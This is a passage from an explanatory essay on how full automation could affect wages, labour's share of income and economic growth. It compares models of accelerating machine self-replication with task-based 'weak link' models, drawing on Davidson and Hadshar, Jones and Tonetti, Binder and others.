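Workers' share of income falls towards zero when machines are perfect substitutes for them. Suppose an economy has $300 trillion of capital, which produces $99 trillion a year (A = 0.33), and workers add $66 trillion, or 40% of total income. After ten years their share is 29% if the economy saves 20% of output, and 6% if it saves 70%. Workers earn $66 trillion a year throughout, so the falling share does not show whether they are poorer.

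Wages in an automated economy could stagnate, rise or fall. If machines are perfect substitutes for workers and technology doesn't improve, wages stay at B, what a worker produces alone. If machines are good but imperfect substitutes, adding machines makes each worker more productive and raises wages. In the earlier example with an elasticity of 2 and 100 workers, raising the number of machines from 100 to 10,000 multiplies output by 30 and the wage by 5.5, while workers' share of income falls from 50% to 9%. Trammell and Korinek show more generally that adding capital can never lower the wage if output depends only on capital and labour, and doubling both doubles output. They compare the arrival of robots to immigration, which need not lower average wages once investment has caught up with the larger population.

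But better robots can lower wages by drawing equipment away from workers. Trammell and Korinek give an example in which some firms use only robots and others combine workers with equipment. When robots improve, owners move capital to the robot-only firms until both kinds of firm earn the same return, which leaves each worker with less equipment. If α is one third, making robots four times as productive halves the wage. Wages then rise only if workers' own productivity grows more than half as fast as robots' does.

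In Hanson's model, wages fall as fast as computer prices, halving every two years, unless people are willing to pay for services that only humans can provide. People who own capital could still become much richer. By contrast, Restrepo (2025) argues in *We Won't be Missed* that people would on average earn more than before full automation. Each worker's pay would be tied to the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work, which would cap wages and stop them from rising with output.

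Much of the difference depends on what work machines leave for people. In Ray and Mookherjee's model, wages can rise without limit while labour's share of income goes to zero, provided that workers can always move to some occupation where robots are poor substitutes for them. The limited evidence on today's economy suggests that automation raises average pay for now. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reports that labour's share of US income fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, and estimates that a further fall caused by automation would raise average wages. That estimate covers partial automation, and some workers can lose out even if average wages rise.

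Treating robots as just another kind of capital hides part of the problem. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, include artificial labour as a separate input in the production function, alongside human labour and physical capital. In their model, adding artificial labour lowers workers' total income if it replaces them easily and raises that income otherwise. They also ask when the income from capital and artificial labour would be enough to pay for further automation without workers' savings.

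### Every job in the loop

Reinvestment is enough for lasting growth only if machines can make more machines without people. Rebelo showed that growth needs only a core of capital goods that producers can make without using, directly or indirectly, anything the economy cannot accumulate. This condition is demanding because indirect inputs count. A robot factory with no staff does not meet it if people still mine its copper, repair its power lines or make its bearings.

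The machines must also be efficient enough to reproduce themselves. Ray and Mookherjee call this the self-replication condition and illustrate it with a robot industry in which the elasticity of substitution between machinery and labour is one half. However much machinery the industry uses, supplying one year of a robot's services takes at least half a year of a worker's labour. If a robot does 60% as much work as a person, robots can supply that labour and have capacity left over. If it does only 40%, each year of robot services uses at least 1.25 years of other robots' time, and the industry cannot run on robots alone. In their example, nobody then builds robots, and labour's share of national income stays at one half. If the elasticity in the robot industry is one or more, the condition always holds, because enough machinery can make up for inefficient robots. When the condition holds,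 Ray and Mookherjee prove that income per person grows without limit, even without technical progress, as long as some households are patient enough to keep saving.

Even a small share of work left to people eventually limits growth. Suppose that building equipment takes fixed amounts of many kinds of work and that machines can do 95% of it. If the people who once did all the work move to the remaining 5%, the industry can expand twentyfold, but after that it can grow only as fast as its workforce. At 18% a year it would reach that point in about 17 years, so the economy could look fully automated for more than a decade before it slowed. Growiec (2022), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, describes the same limit. Automating some steps of a complex task raises the demand for people in the remaining steps, and growth stays limited until machines can do every step.

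Restrepo's version of the condition is less strict. He separates bottleneck work, without which output cannot keep growing, from supplementary work, such as arts and crafts, which can stay at a fixed scale while output grows. Only bottleneck work has to be automated for growth to continue, and he proves that an economy with enough computing power will automate all of it. Output then grows at the same rate as computing power. But he assumes that computing power will grow without limit and that computers can control whatever machinery physical work requires. An economy would have to build those computers and machines itself, so his proof does not show whether it could do so without people.

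## The view that growth would keep speeding up as machines improve

In an economy where machines do all the work, the number of machines that a machine can build in a year, A, would probably rise. Engineers have improved machines throughout industrial history, and AI systems able to do every job could do engineering too. Capital grows at sA − d, where s is the share of output reinvested and d is the depreciation rate, so each rise in A raises the growth rate. Some researchers therefore expect growth in a fully automated economy to keep speeding up until it reaches a physical limit.

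### Growth when A rises

Suppose an economy saves half its output, 5% of its machines wear out each year, and A starts at 0.33. The table compares a fixed A with one that rises by 5% a year, and it leaves out anything that people produce.

| Year | A | Growth of capital a year | Doubling time | Capital (start = 1) | Capital if A stays at 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 11.5% | 6.0 years | 1 | 1 |
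| 10 | 0.54 | 22% | 3.1 years | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 40% | 1.7 years | 107 | 10 |
| 30 | 1.48 | 69% | 1.0 year | 21,800 | 32 |

In Solow's economy, with α at one third, technology that improved by 5% a year would make output per worker grow at a steady 7.5% a year. Here the same improvement makes the growth rate itself climb, because additional machines do not run into diminishing returns. Growth speeds up even more sharply if A rises with the number of machines, for example because a larger stock does more research. Each doubling of the stock then improves the machines that produce the next doubling.

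Tom Davidson examined this kind of feedback in a 2021 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He argued that for most of history, more people had more ideas, better ideas raised output, and higher output fed more people, so growth sped up. This feedback ended in the late nineteenth century, when families began to have fewer children as they grew richer. AI systems could restore it, because an economy can use extra output to build more of them. He defined explosive growth as world output growing by at least 30% a year, roughly ten times its recent rate. The economist Wim Naudé uses the same threshold but concludes that such growth is not imminent.

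### Where better machines would come from

AI systems could improve machines by doing research, and a larger economy could run more of these systems. Firms also learn by producing. Engineers describe this with a learning curve, in which the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. Data gathered in use is a third source of improvement, since developers can use the examples one robot records at work to train the software for every other robot.

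Each of these sources of improvement could run down. Researchers may use up the easy discoveries. Gains from production experience may slow because a mature industry takes decades to double its cumulative output. Training on the millionth recording of a robot picking up a bolt improves performance less than training on the hundredth. The sources also overlap in the data. For example, a learning curve for solar panels reflects both factory practice and laboratory research from the same years.

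### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

Davidson and Rose Hadshar's 2025 essay for Forethought, *The Industrial Explosion*, bases its argument mainly on learning from production. The essay, which they call a rough research note, describes three stages.

In the first, AI systems direct human workers. Phones or sensors let the AI watch people work and advise them in real time, and the AI redesigns factory processes and coordinates large projects. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average, and the best firms are about three times as productive as the average one. The number of manual workers might also double as AI takes over office jobs. Multiplying these factors (2 × 3 × 2) gives 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to a tenfold rise in physical output.

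That multiplication works only if equipment grows in proportion to labour. Twice as many workers, each twice as productive, supply four times the labour. With the same machines, that raises output 2.5-fold in a Cobb-Douglas economy with an α of one third, so the total gain is about 7.6-fold. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 0.5 and the two have equal weights, the total gain is less than fivefold. Some readers also doubted that the manual workforce could double quickly, since manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide.

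In the second stage, robots replace human workers and capital becomes self-reproducing. In the third, nanotechnology, very small machines do the building. Small things can take in material faster relative to their weight, and small organisms reproduce faster than large ones. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days, so Davidson and Hadshar put the fastest plausible doubling time at days or weeks. Critics replied that evolution need not have found the fastest possible design.

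### The first doubling of the robots

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the starting speed of the second stage in two ways, both assuming today's physical technology and plentiful AI to control it. One estimate uses American manufacturers, which produced about $2.6 trillion of value added in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. At that rate, they would need about two years to produce as much value as their capital is worth. Robots would have to replace workers who account for roughly half of costs, but factories could run day and night, and better management by AI might shorten the time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less. The calculation omits the mines and power stations that supply manufacturers, which would also have to double.

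The other estimate starts from a humanoid robot. An American labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works around the clock and twice as productively would do $240,000 worth of work a year, and it costs about $100,000 to make, so it would pay for itself in five months. But that cost is based on existing factories, whose construction costs are spread over a decade or so. If the number of robots doubled every year, factories would have to be built just as fast, which would raise the cost of buildings and machinery per robot about tenfold. With this correction and a saving from free AI labour, the authors again arrive at about a year, although they trust this method less. They also price the robot's work at today's wages, which would fall if robots became plentiful without enough other equipment to use.

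They estimate in the main text and summary that the first doubling would take around a year, but at the end of the appendix they suggest a few years. For comparison, the world's stock of robots last took six years to double, with people building them.

### From learning curves to doubling times

If robots become twice as easy to make, their growth rate roughly doubles. Davidson and Hadshar had no reliable learning curve for robots, so they gathered figures from other industries. Production had to double 1 to 2.5 times to halve the cost of computer hardware, 2 to 10 times for energy technologies and 1 to 10 times for chemicals. For the whole economy, they use 3 doublings. They conclude that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

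The table applies this rule, starting from a first doubling that takes a year and shortening each later one by the same proportion.

| Doublings before the growth rate doubles | Time to reach 8 times as many robots | Time to reach 1,024 times as many | Length of the tenth doubling | Total time for any number of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 years | 2.0 years | 17 hours | under 2.0 years |
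| 3 | 2.4 years | 4.4 years | 46 days | under 4.9 years |
| 5 | 2.6 years | 5.8 years | 105 days | under 7.8 years |
| Technology never improves | 3 years | 10 years | 1 year | no limit |

The first few doublings of the robot population take about as long under every assumption about how quickly growth speeds up. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, the population would be doubling weekly once it had grown 140,000-fold. Fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots existed when Davidson and Hadshar wrote, so that would be about 14 billion robots. They estimate that the Earth could support 100 trillion humanoids, assuming that 5% of incoming sunlight powers them at 100 watts each. Extending their most optimistic learning curve to that number gives doubling times of less than a second, which suggests that no learning curve can hold over such a range.

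A bigger problem is that robots are only one part of the capital that has to be reproduced. They start from a tiny base, so they could double ten times while the world's stock of steelworks and power lines barely grew and those industries gained almost no production experience. In the machine shop, a tool and its robot cost the same, and the maximum growth rate was 15% a year. If robots became free and machine tools did not improve, the rate would rise only to 35%. Davidson and Hadshar say that one type of capital with a poor learning curve could hold back the rest, and call this a big uncertainty.

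Readers also questioned the learning rates. The figure for computer chips is 0.2, meaning that a fifth of a doubling halves the cost, whereas the usual estimates imply that this takes two or three doublings of output. The mismatch arises because the figures for chips, farming and the whole economy come from a 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which counts research spending instead of units produced. Using them for robots means assuming that robot research doubles whenever the number of robots does. Davidson and Hadshar find this reasonable, since twice as many robots give twice as many chances to gather data and run experiments. One reader argued in the other direction, that far more capable AI engineers would learn more from each doubling than people have. That may well be true, but historical data cannot show how much more.

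### The energy needed to build the next power supply

Another objection was that a solar-powered factory cannot double faster than its panels can supply the energy to make more panels. A power source's energy payback time is how long it takes to produce the energy used to build it. In an example from *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4*, a panel that takes 100 megajoules to build and yields 10 megajoules a day pays back in ten days. Real panels take much longer. The blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2020) put the payback time of energy-efficient panels at under a year.

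If a solar panel took one year to generate the energy used to make it, an economy that used all its solar power to make more panels could double its supply in about eight months. If it used only a third of the power for panels and the rest for steel, chips and robots, doubling would take about two years. Better robots would not shorten that time unless they also reduced the energy needed to make panels.

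Defenders of faster growth answer that payback time depends on technology. Duckweed, a small floating plant that lives on sunlight, can double in days, and fusion power might replace solar panels. This reply is persuasive for the distant future, but it barely applies to the first doublings, for which Davidson and Hadshar assume today's technology. Lemoine (2025), in *Energy and Growth*, derives a related condition for growth to last at all. The energy a source returns must stay above a certain multiple of the energy invested in it, and in the long run only manufactured sources such as solar panels can meet this condition.

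### How research and reinvestment strengthen each other

Whether research alone could speed up growth depends on how much harder each discovery is than the last. Suppose the number of machines is fixed, the machines do all the research, and total research has to double three times for A to double. Better machines do more research, but not enough to keep up, so each doubling of A takes about four times as long as the one before. If A doubled with less than one doubling of total research, its growth rate would keep rising even without new machines.

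If the economy also reinvests its output, research grows with the number of machines as well as their quality, and A doubles each time capital doubles three times. This is the middle case in the robot table, where growth accelerates without end. Reinvestment with A fixed gives steady growth, and research on a fixed stock of machines gives slowing growth. Together they make growth accelerate, even though research has become no easier. This is why Trammell and Korinek expect automated research to speed up the change that fully automated production would bring, but think it might not cause that change by itself.

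Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, study an economy in which machines do only some of the work. Their model is semi-endogenous, meaning that ideas get harder to find, so steady growth needs ever more research. Automation strengthens two feedback loops. In the first, research in one sector makes research in others more productive, as when better chips help software developers. In the second, higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas, even if neither would alone.

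Davidson and colleagues run a simple simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, in which software research is fully automated and other sectors are only 5% automated. Output in the simulation becomes infinite within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if machines take over tasks fast enough, but other economists disagree with them about whether the last research tasks would be easy to automate. The short timetable also depends on software research being fully automated from the start.

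An earlier Forethought essay, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, gives rough odds that each of three feedback loops could sustain accelerating AI progress by itself: about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip designs and 80% for making more chips. The chip-making loop is the closest to plain reinvestment.

All these results rest on estimates of the returns to research, which economists make from historical data. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the usual method for AI software, which compares growth in the quality of algorithms with growth in research effort. If quality has grown faster, the returns are high enough for automated research to accelerate by itself. This method can give the wrong answer if a million AI researchers working at once achieve much less than the same effort spread over many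 years, which could happen because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

*Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* points out that research effort in Bloom's figures may have risen because firms spread it over more products. When one product becomes too hard to improve, entrepreneurs replace it with a new one that still has room for improvement. If so, rising effort does not prove that ideas in general are getting harder to find, and it is less clear how much extra AI research would add to growth.

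### Data as the source of improvement

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models machines that are improved by data rather than by researchers. Its economy consists of many tasks, each done by people or machines, whichever is cheaper. Each unit of a task produced adds a unit of data about that task, and data does not wear out. A machine's productivity at the task is proportional to the data raised to a power η between 0 and 1, so each additional unit of data helps, but by less than the one before.

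If the stock of machines is fixed, this loop is weak. If η = 0.5 and machines do all the work, output rises by about the same amount each year, so growth is around 10% after ten years and 1% after a hundred. In the full model, the share of tasks left to people also shrinks slowly, and machines remain too costly for a long tail of work. Without new data, machines alone would give at most steady growth.

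When households can also save and build machines, Farboodi and colleagues prove that output becomes infinite at a finite date. More machines produce more data, and the data makes every later machine more productive. With η = 0.5, A doubles roughly once for every two doublings of capital, within the range of one to five that Davidson and Hadshar took from learning curves. The proof holds even if η is small and machines wear out quickly. It also holds if tasks are poor substitutes, because machines eventually take over nearly all of them. Wages still stagnate in the long run.

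The proof assumes that machines will eventually be able to do every task, given enough data, and that their productivity has no ceiling. The formula for data comes from language models, whose errors fall predictably as developers add training data. Farboodi and colleagues call it a substantial assumption that fewer errors lead to higher economic productivity. That assumption seems plausible for customer service, but in a blast furnace, better data can cut waste and downtime only until little of either remains.

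### What it means for output to become infinite

A quantity reaches infinity at a finite date if each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time of the one before. If the first takes a year, the second six months and the third three months, infinitely many doublings fit into two years. Economists call this a singularity. If A rises by 5% a year regardless of the economy's size, the growth rate also rises without limit, but the economy never reaches a singularity.

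No economist expects infinite output, since the Earth receives only so much sunlight and machines cannot work infinitely fast. At least one of the model's assumptions must therefore fail by the date on which it predicts infinite output, but the model does not show which one, or whether growth would then level off or collapse. Its prediction for the years well before that date is more useful, and a limit on speed need not change it much. Suppose that robots first double in a year, that their growth rate rises smoothly and doubles with every three doublings of their number, and that no doubling can take less than six months. A thousandfold increase then takes 5.9 years, compared with 4.4 without the limit. The starting speed matters much more. If the first doubling takes five years, the same increase takes about 22 years even with no limit on speed.

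## The view that tasks machines cannot do would hold growth back

Growth keeps speeding up in those models because machines eventually do all the work that production needs. Many economists expect people to keep some of that work for decades. They argue that a few human tasks, called bottlenecks or weak links, can hold back a whole economy even if machines become extremely good at everything else.

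### Why the slowest tasks set the pace

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, model an economy as many tasks, each done by people or by machines. Output needs all of them, and more of one task makes up poorly for less of another (the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one). For example, a hospital can make up for only a little of a nurse shortage by buying more scans.

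Suppose machines do a third of the tasks and people do the rest. Capital K and labour L are multiples of their starting amounts, so both begin at 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, output is

Y = 1 / (1/(3K) + 2/(3L))

| Capital, with labour fixed at 1 | Output | Capital's share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.20 | 20% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 11% |
| 10 | 1.43 | 5% |
| 100 | 1.49 | 0.5% |
| Unlimited | 1.50 | 0% |

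With unlimited capital, the first term in the formula falls to zero and output levels off at 1.5, so the economy becomes only 50% richer.

The last column shows why. The things machines make become so cheap that people spend less on them in total and more on the tasks that people still do. The economist William Baumol described this pattern, now known as Baumol's cost disease, in 1967. Farming is the standard example. Its productivity rose quickly, and its share of GDP has fallen towards zero.

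Charles Jones of Stanford, who worked on both main papers on this view, illustrates it with computers. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes him saying that a desk today holds about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, though its owner is not 100 million times more productive. In Jones (2026), *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, he explains that computers invert matrices very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

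Automation can still sustain growth because firms keep moving tasks from people to machines. In Aghion and colleagues' model, automating more tasks raises capital's share of income, while the falling price of what machines make lowers it. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, people concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, output per worker grows steadily, and capital's share levels off, even though the share of tasks done by people approaches zero. With an elasticity of 0.5, automating 1% of the remaining tasks a year gives long-run growth of 2% a year. This could explain how two centuries of automation were compatible with the steady growth rates and income shares that Kaldor described.

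### What automation contributed to past growth

In the March 2026 draft of *Past Automation and Future AI*, Jones and Tonetti use the task model to measure how much American growth came from automation. They rely on official figures for private business from 1950 to 2023, farming from 1950 to 2021, and four industries from 1987 to 2017. The National Bureau of Economic Research issued a later version as a working paper in November 2026.

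In their model, a firm gives a task to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving faster than a person would.

The official data do not record which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to list 100 or more essential tasks for each sector and estimate how far machines had taken over each one in different years. By these estimates, the automated share for private business was 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. That means machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

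Output per hour, adjusted for changes in labour's share of income, grew by 2.3% a year. With an elasticity between tasks of 0.3, automation at 1.7% a year would by itself produce growth of 1.7 / (1 − 0.3), or 2.4%. This leaves no growth to attribute to people getting better at their own tasks or to general technical progress. The 1.2% annual growth in total factor productivity must therefore have come from better machines. Since capital earned about 35% of income, machines must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did.

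Jones and Tonetti then suppose that no more tasks had been automated after 1950, while machines improved at the already automated tasks as quickly as they did. By 2023, capital's share of income would have been close to zero instead of 42%, because machines would have become very good at tasks on which people spent almost nothing. Productivity growth would have been 87% lower.

This result depends heavily on two uncertain numbers, the elasticity between tasks and the speed of automation. The loss is 57% if the elasticity is 0.1 and 134% if it is 0.5. A loss above 100% means that productivity would have fallen without new automation. If machines took over tasks only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the calculation no longer shows that machines improved much faster than people. In their January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti called the ChatGPT estimates the weak link in their results. They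 also assume that firms tend to automate the tasks that use the most labour, which seems reasonable, but they have not tested it.

If the result is roughly right, an economy gains little when machines get better at tasks they already do, and much more when they take on new ones. A technology that could take over tasks much faster than past machines would therefore speed up growth, though it is unclear by how much.

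### What the view implies for AI

Suppose AI could do a group of tasks infinitely well while everything else stayed the same. Jones and Tonetti show that output would rise by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where s is the share of GDP spent on those tasks and σ is the elasticity between tasks. Software accounts for about 2% of GDP, so infinitely good software would make the United States about 2% richer at an elasticity of 0.5. Office work and other cognitive labour account for about a third. Doing all of it infinitely well would raise output by less than 20% at an elasticity of 0.3 and by 50% at 0.5, as in the table above. At 0.75, output would more than triple.

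Daron Acemoglu, who won the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, shaped that year's debate with a much lower estimate, that AI would raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. Liang's Chinese essay *谁想体验一把集体失业？* (2026) explains that Acemoglu multiplied the share of tasks AI would affect by the average saving on each. He expected AI to take over about 4.6% of tasks by value and to cut their cost by about 14%.

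This method, which economists call Hulten's theorem, is accurate for small changes but less reliable for large ones. *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), an opinion piece in The Korea Times, uses the same multiplication to argue that doubling productivity in manufacturing, law and banking, which make up about 20% of the American and British economies, would raise output by only 20%. At an elasticity of 0.5, the gain would be about 11%, because customers would not want twice as much legal work, though it would be larger if workers moved from those industries to others.

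Economists have since questioned Acemoglu's inputs more than his multiplication. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who made different choices about the data, put the gain at 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times Acemoglu's figure. Binder objects that an estimate of this kind in effect assumes AI will keep its 2023 abilities for a decade. That is a fair criticism of the estimate as a forecast, since AI systems now write much of the code at AI companies and have produced new mathematical proofs. But Liang notes that growth in China and the United States had not visibly risen by mid-2026. The statistics so far are compatible with either a small effect or a large one that has not arrived yet.

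Acemoglu's estimate and the infinite-software calculation both leave out research that lets machines take over more tasks. Jones and Tonetti add this feedback to their model: output funds research, research improves machines, better machines take over more tasks, and output rises again. They run the model forward at two speeds.

| | Machines improve as in private business since 1950 | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
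|---|---|---|
| Improvement, compared with people | 3.6 points a year faster | 9.5 points a year faster |
| Growth at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% by 2075 | over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Long-run outcome | high but finite growth | infinite output before 2060 |

In the slow case, average income in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be if growth stayed at 2%. The bottom row assumes that the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. If people must always do 3% of the tasks, growth in both cases eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. In the slow case, this limit makes no visible difference for the first 75 years, so the next few decades of data would not show whether some tasks will always need people.

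Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the feedback with a number, Φ. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1 and settles at Φn / (1 − Φ) if it is below 1, where n is population growth. Φ is 0.95 in the slow case and about 2 in the fast case. With population growing by 1% a year, even the slow case eventually leads to growth of 19% a year. This long-run rate is very sensitive to small changes, though. If population grew by only 0.3% a year, like the projected American labour force, the same formula gives 5.7%.

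Jones and Tonetti's main projection for income in 2060 fell from 19% above its old trend in the January 2026 version to 13% above it in the March version. In May, Jones presented a faster version of the computer-industry case, called "Moore's Law Everywhere", in which growth reaches 13%. He has worked for the AI company Anthropic since the end of June 2026, while on leave from Stanford. According to a note with the Chinese translation of his article, the company approached him after he had finished writing it. Jones writes in that article that growth could exceed 5% a year if machines eventually take over nearly all the weak links.

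Other economists who accept that AI is improving very quickly make similar near-term forecasts. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. They make no claim about 2080 or 2100.

### What measured elasticities can tell

These forecasts depend on how easily one task can substitute for another. Economists have not measured this directly, but they have often measured the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2022) explain why the average published estimate, 0.9, is too high. One reason is publication bias. An imprecise study can produce a negative elasticity, which makes no economic sense, so researchers may discard it, while an estimate that is too high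 by the same amount looks plausible and gets published. The average falls to 0.3 after correcting for this bias, for studies that compare whole countries, and for studies that leave out how firms choose their amount of capital.

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for the elasticity between tasks. They argue that it can be no higher than the elasticity between capital and labour, because firms facing higher wages can also move tasks from people to machines. They also point out that computing power has grown enormously since 2000, yet the share of American business income paid to the owners of computers and other information technology fell from about 4.3% to 3.0%. If computing had been a good substitute for other inputs, its share should have risen.

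Evidence on AI itself is only beginning to appear. Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026), in *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, treat AI chips as a separate kind of capital. They estimate that the quality-adjusted price of AI hardware fell by 97% between 2013 and 2024. The American stock grew from $15 billion in 2018 to $625 billion in 2024, in 2019 dollars. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of about 0.89 between AI capital and a combination of skilled workers and equipment, which makes AI a weak complement to skilled work. In their model, halving the price of AI raises output by about 1%.

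An elasticity of 0.89 implies a much larger gain from AI than 0.3 does. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that AI earns 2.4% of national income, close to the weight Luduvice and Pinheiro give it in production. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, unlimited AI would then raise output by 1% at an elasticity of 0.3 and by about 22% at 0.89. At exactly one, the gain would have no limit. A few years of data on such a small input are not enough to distinguish 0.89 from one with confidence.

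Past estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour come from machines that needed people to run them, so they may not apply to machines that can do new tasks. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) points out that in task models this elasticity depends on the share of tasks that machines can do, so the old estimates would no longer describe the economy if AI changed that share. Perfect substitution, which the AK model assumes, would require an elasticity far above any that economists have measured. These measurements are strong evidence against perfect substitution today, but only weak evidence against it in an economy whose machines can do everything.

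AI is less likely to change the elasticity between tasks. AI that can write unlimited software does not make software a better replacement for child care. But AI could change how many tasks people still have to do, and Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) centres its reply to Jones on this point. It argues that if general-purpose robots match people around 2030, the remaining weak links will be things like energy, which an economy can expand by investing, and the elasticity will cease to matter. The last claim goes a little too far, because an industry with slowly improving machines could still hold back the others, as machine tools did when robots became free. The main disagreement is about how soon machines can do each task, which Jones and Tonetti extrapolate from the past and Bayesian Investor from recent AI progress.

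*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) adds that researchers would focus on the bottlenecks. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a new idea improves machines on every task according to a fixed pattern. In practice, a firm whose most expensive remaining worker was an electrician would have good reason to pay for research on a robot electrician. Farboodi and colleagues find a similar effect in their model of machines that learn from data. If tasks are poor substitutes for one another, investment flows towards those with the least data. The strength of this effect depends on whether the last tasks are hard to automate or have merely been neglected.

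### If people keep one task in twenty

Binder accepts that machines may be unable to do some tasks, but he thinks this would hold growth back less than it seems. If people keep one task in twenty, workers freed from the other tasks can move to it, and production can grow twentyfold before running short of workers. At his rate of one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years. He thinks AI will probably have learned to do the remaining task by then.

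To check this with the task model, suppose that people did every task at first, that all tasks were equally important, and that machines then took over 95% of them and could do an unlimited amount of each. The table shows how much output could rise.

| Elasticity between tasks | Freed workers stay idle | Freed workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | no rise | 20-fold |
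| 0.3 | 3.6-fold | 72-fold |
| 0.5 | 20-fold | 400-fold |

Binder's twentyfold is therefore a cautious estimate for the right-hand column. Jones and Tonetti's calculations of infinite automation belong in the left-hand column, since they hold everything else constant. If the office workers replaced by AI moved into the remaining human jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the gain from infinitely good cognitive work at an elasticity of 0.3 would be about 48% instead of less than 20%. Even that gain is modest, because AI would have taken over only half of human work and the amount of other capital stays the same.

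The right-hand column depends on whether freed workers can move to the remaining tasks. Some of the tasks that Jones and Tonetti expect to stay human for decades take training, such as rewiring an old building or negotiating a business deal. If only a quarter of the freed workers could do the remaining work, its workforce would grow 5.75-fold, and so could output if tasks must be done in fixed proportions. Machines also already do much of today's work. If people now do 19% of all tasks, as the ChatGPT estimates imply, and keep 5%, the workforce for those tasks can grow less than fourfold. Binder's number holds only if people keep a twentieth of what they do now.

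It also matters whether the remaining task has to grow with output, as Restrepo's bottleneck work does. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) sets out his formal definition, which also covers a task whose amount stays limited while the value of one more unit rises without limit. If the law required a human inspector to approve every new factory, a thousand times as many factories would need a thousand times as many inspections, so inspection would be a bottleneck. A board of directors that set the goals for an automated steel company would not be a bottleneck, because it could do the same job for a company ten times the size.

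Whether tasks that machines cannot do would hold growth back depends on the kind of output. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a single final good is used for consumption, investment and research, so making a new machine tool requires the same mix of tasks as everything else in the economy, including kindergarten teaching and professional sport. Binder counts only the tasks that go into making more machines, power plants and materials. He considers it irrelevant to that growth whether AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters. His argument seems stronger for industrial production. But industry also has human bottlenecks, such as repairs in awkward places and approvals that regulators require, and nobody has counted how many would remain after a serious attempt to remove them.

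### Physical output and GDP

Another difference is that Binder calculates how fast an economy could increase its physical production, while economists usually forecast GDP, which weights each good by its price. He does not convert his results to GDP because prices would change too much.

The example economy from the start of this section shows how much faster physical output can grow than GDP. Suppose the output of machine-made goods doubles every year for ten years, a 1,024-fold increase, while people supply the same services as before. Machine-made goods are a third of spending at first, and the elasticity of substitution between them and services is 0.5. GDP grows by about 20% in the first year, 11% in the second, 6% in the third and 3% in the fourth, and after ten years it is 50% higher. By then the price of machine-made goods has fallen to about a millionth of its old level relative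 to services, so further increases in their output add almost nothing to GDP. If GDP were calculated at the first year's prices, it would instead rise 342-fold.

Both descriptions are correct. An economy like this could build an enormous number of houses or weapons, and Binder argues that military power and material abundance depend on such quantities. But if its people mostly wanted more nursing and teaching from other people, they would feel only moderately richer. He concedes that cost disease is real and that human services would become expensive compared with manufactured goods.

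People would still provide some services even if machines could. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), an essay on the website of the American policy institute FAI, points out that machines have long been able to pour coffee, yet people in rich cities still pay for baristas. Customers can afford them because the rest of the economy is productive. Tasks like this limit GDP growth without limiting what factories can make.

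The difference in measurement explains only part of the disagreement. Moll and Imas are replying to forecasts about economic growth itself, including one of 10% to 15% a year from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and one of 30% or more from the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner. Both forecasts are too high if weak links hold growth to 4% or 5%.

GDP would also grow quickly if owners spent most of their income on more machines. Jones and Tonetti assume that the economy always invests 20% of its output. If machine-made capital goods stayed at 20% of spending and their quantity doubled every year, they would add about 15% a year to GDP. At half of spending, they would add about 41%. In the example above, people buy goods to use them and spend less on machine-made ones as their prices fall, but owners who want machines to build more machines have no such reason to cut their spending.

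## How fast factories and machine tools could reproduce themselves

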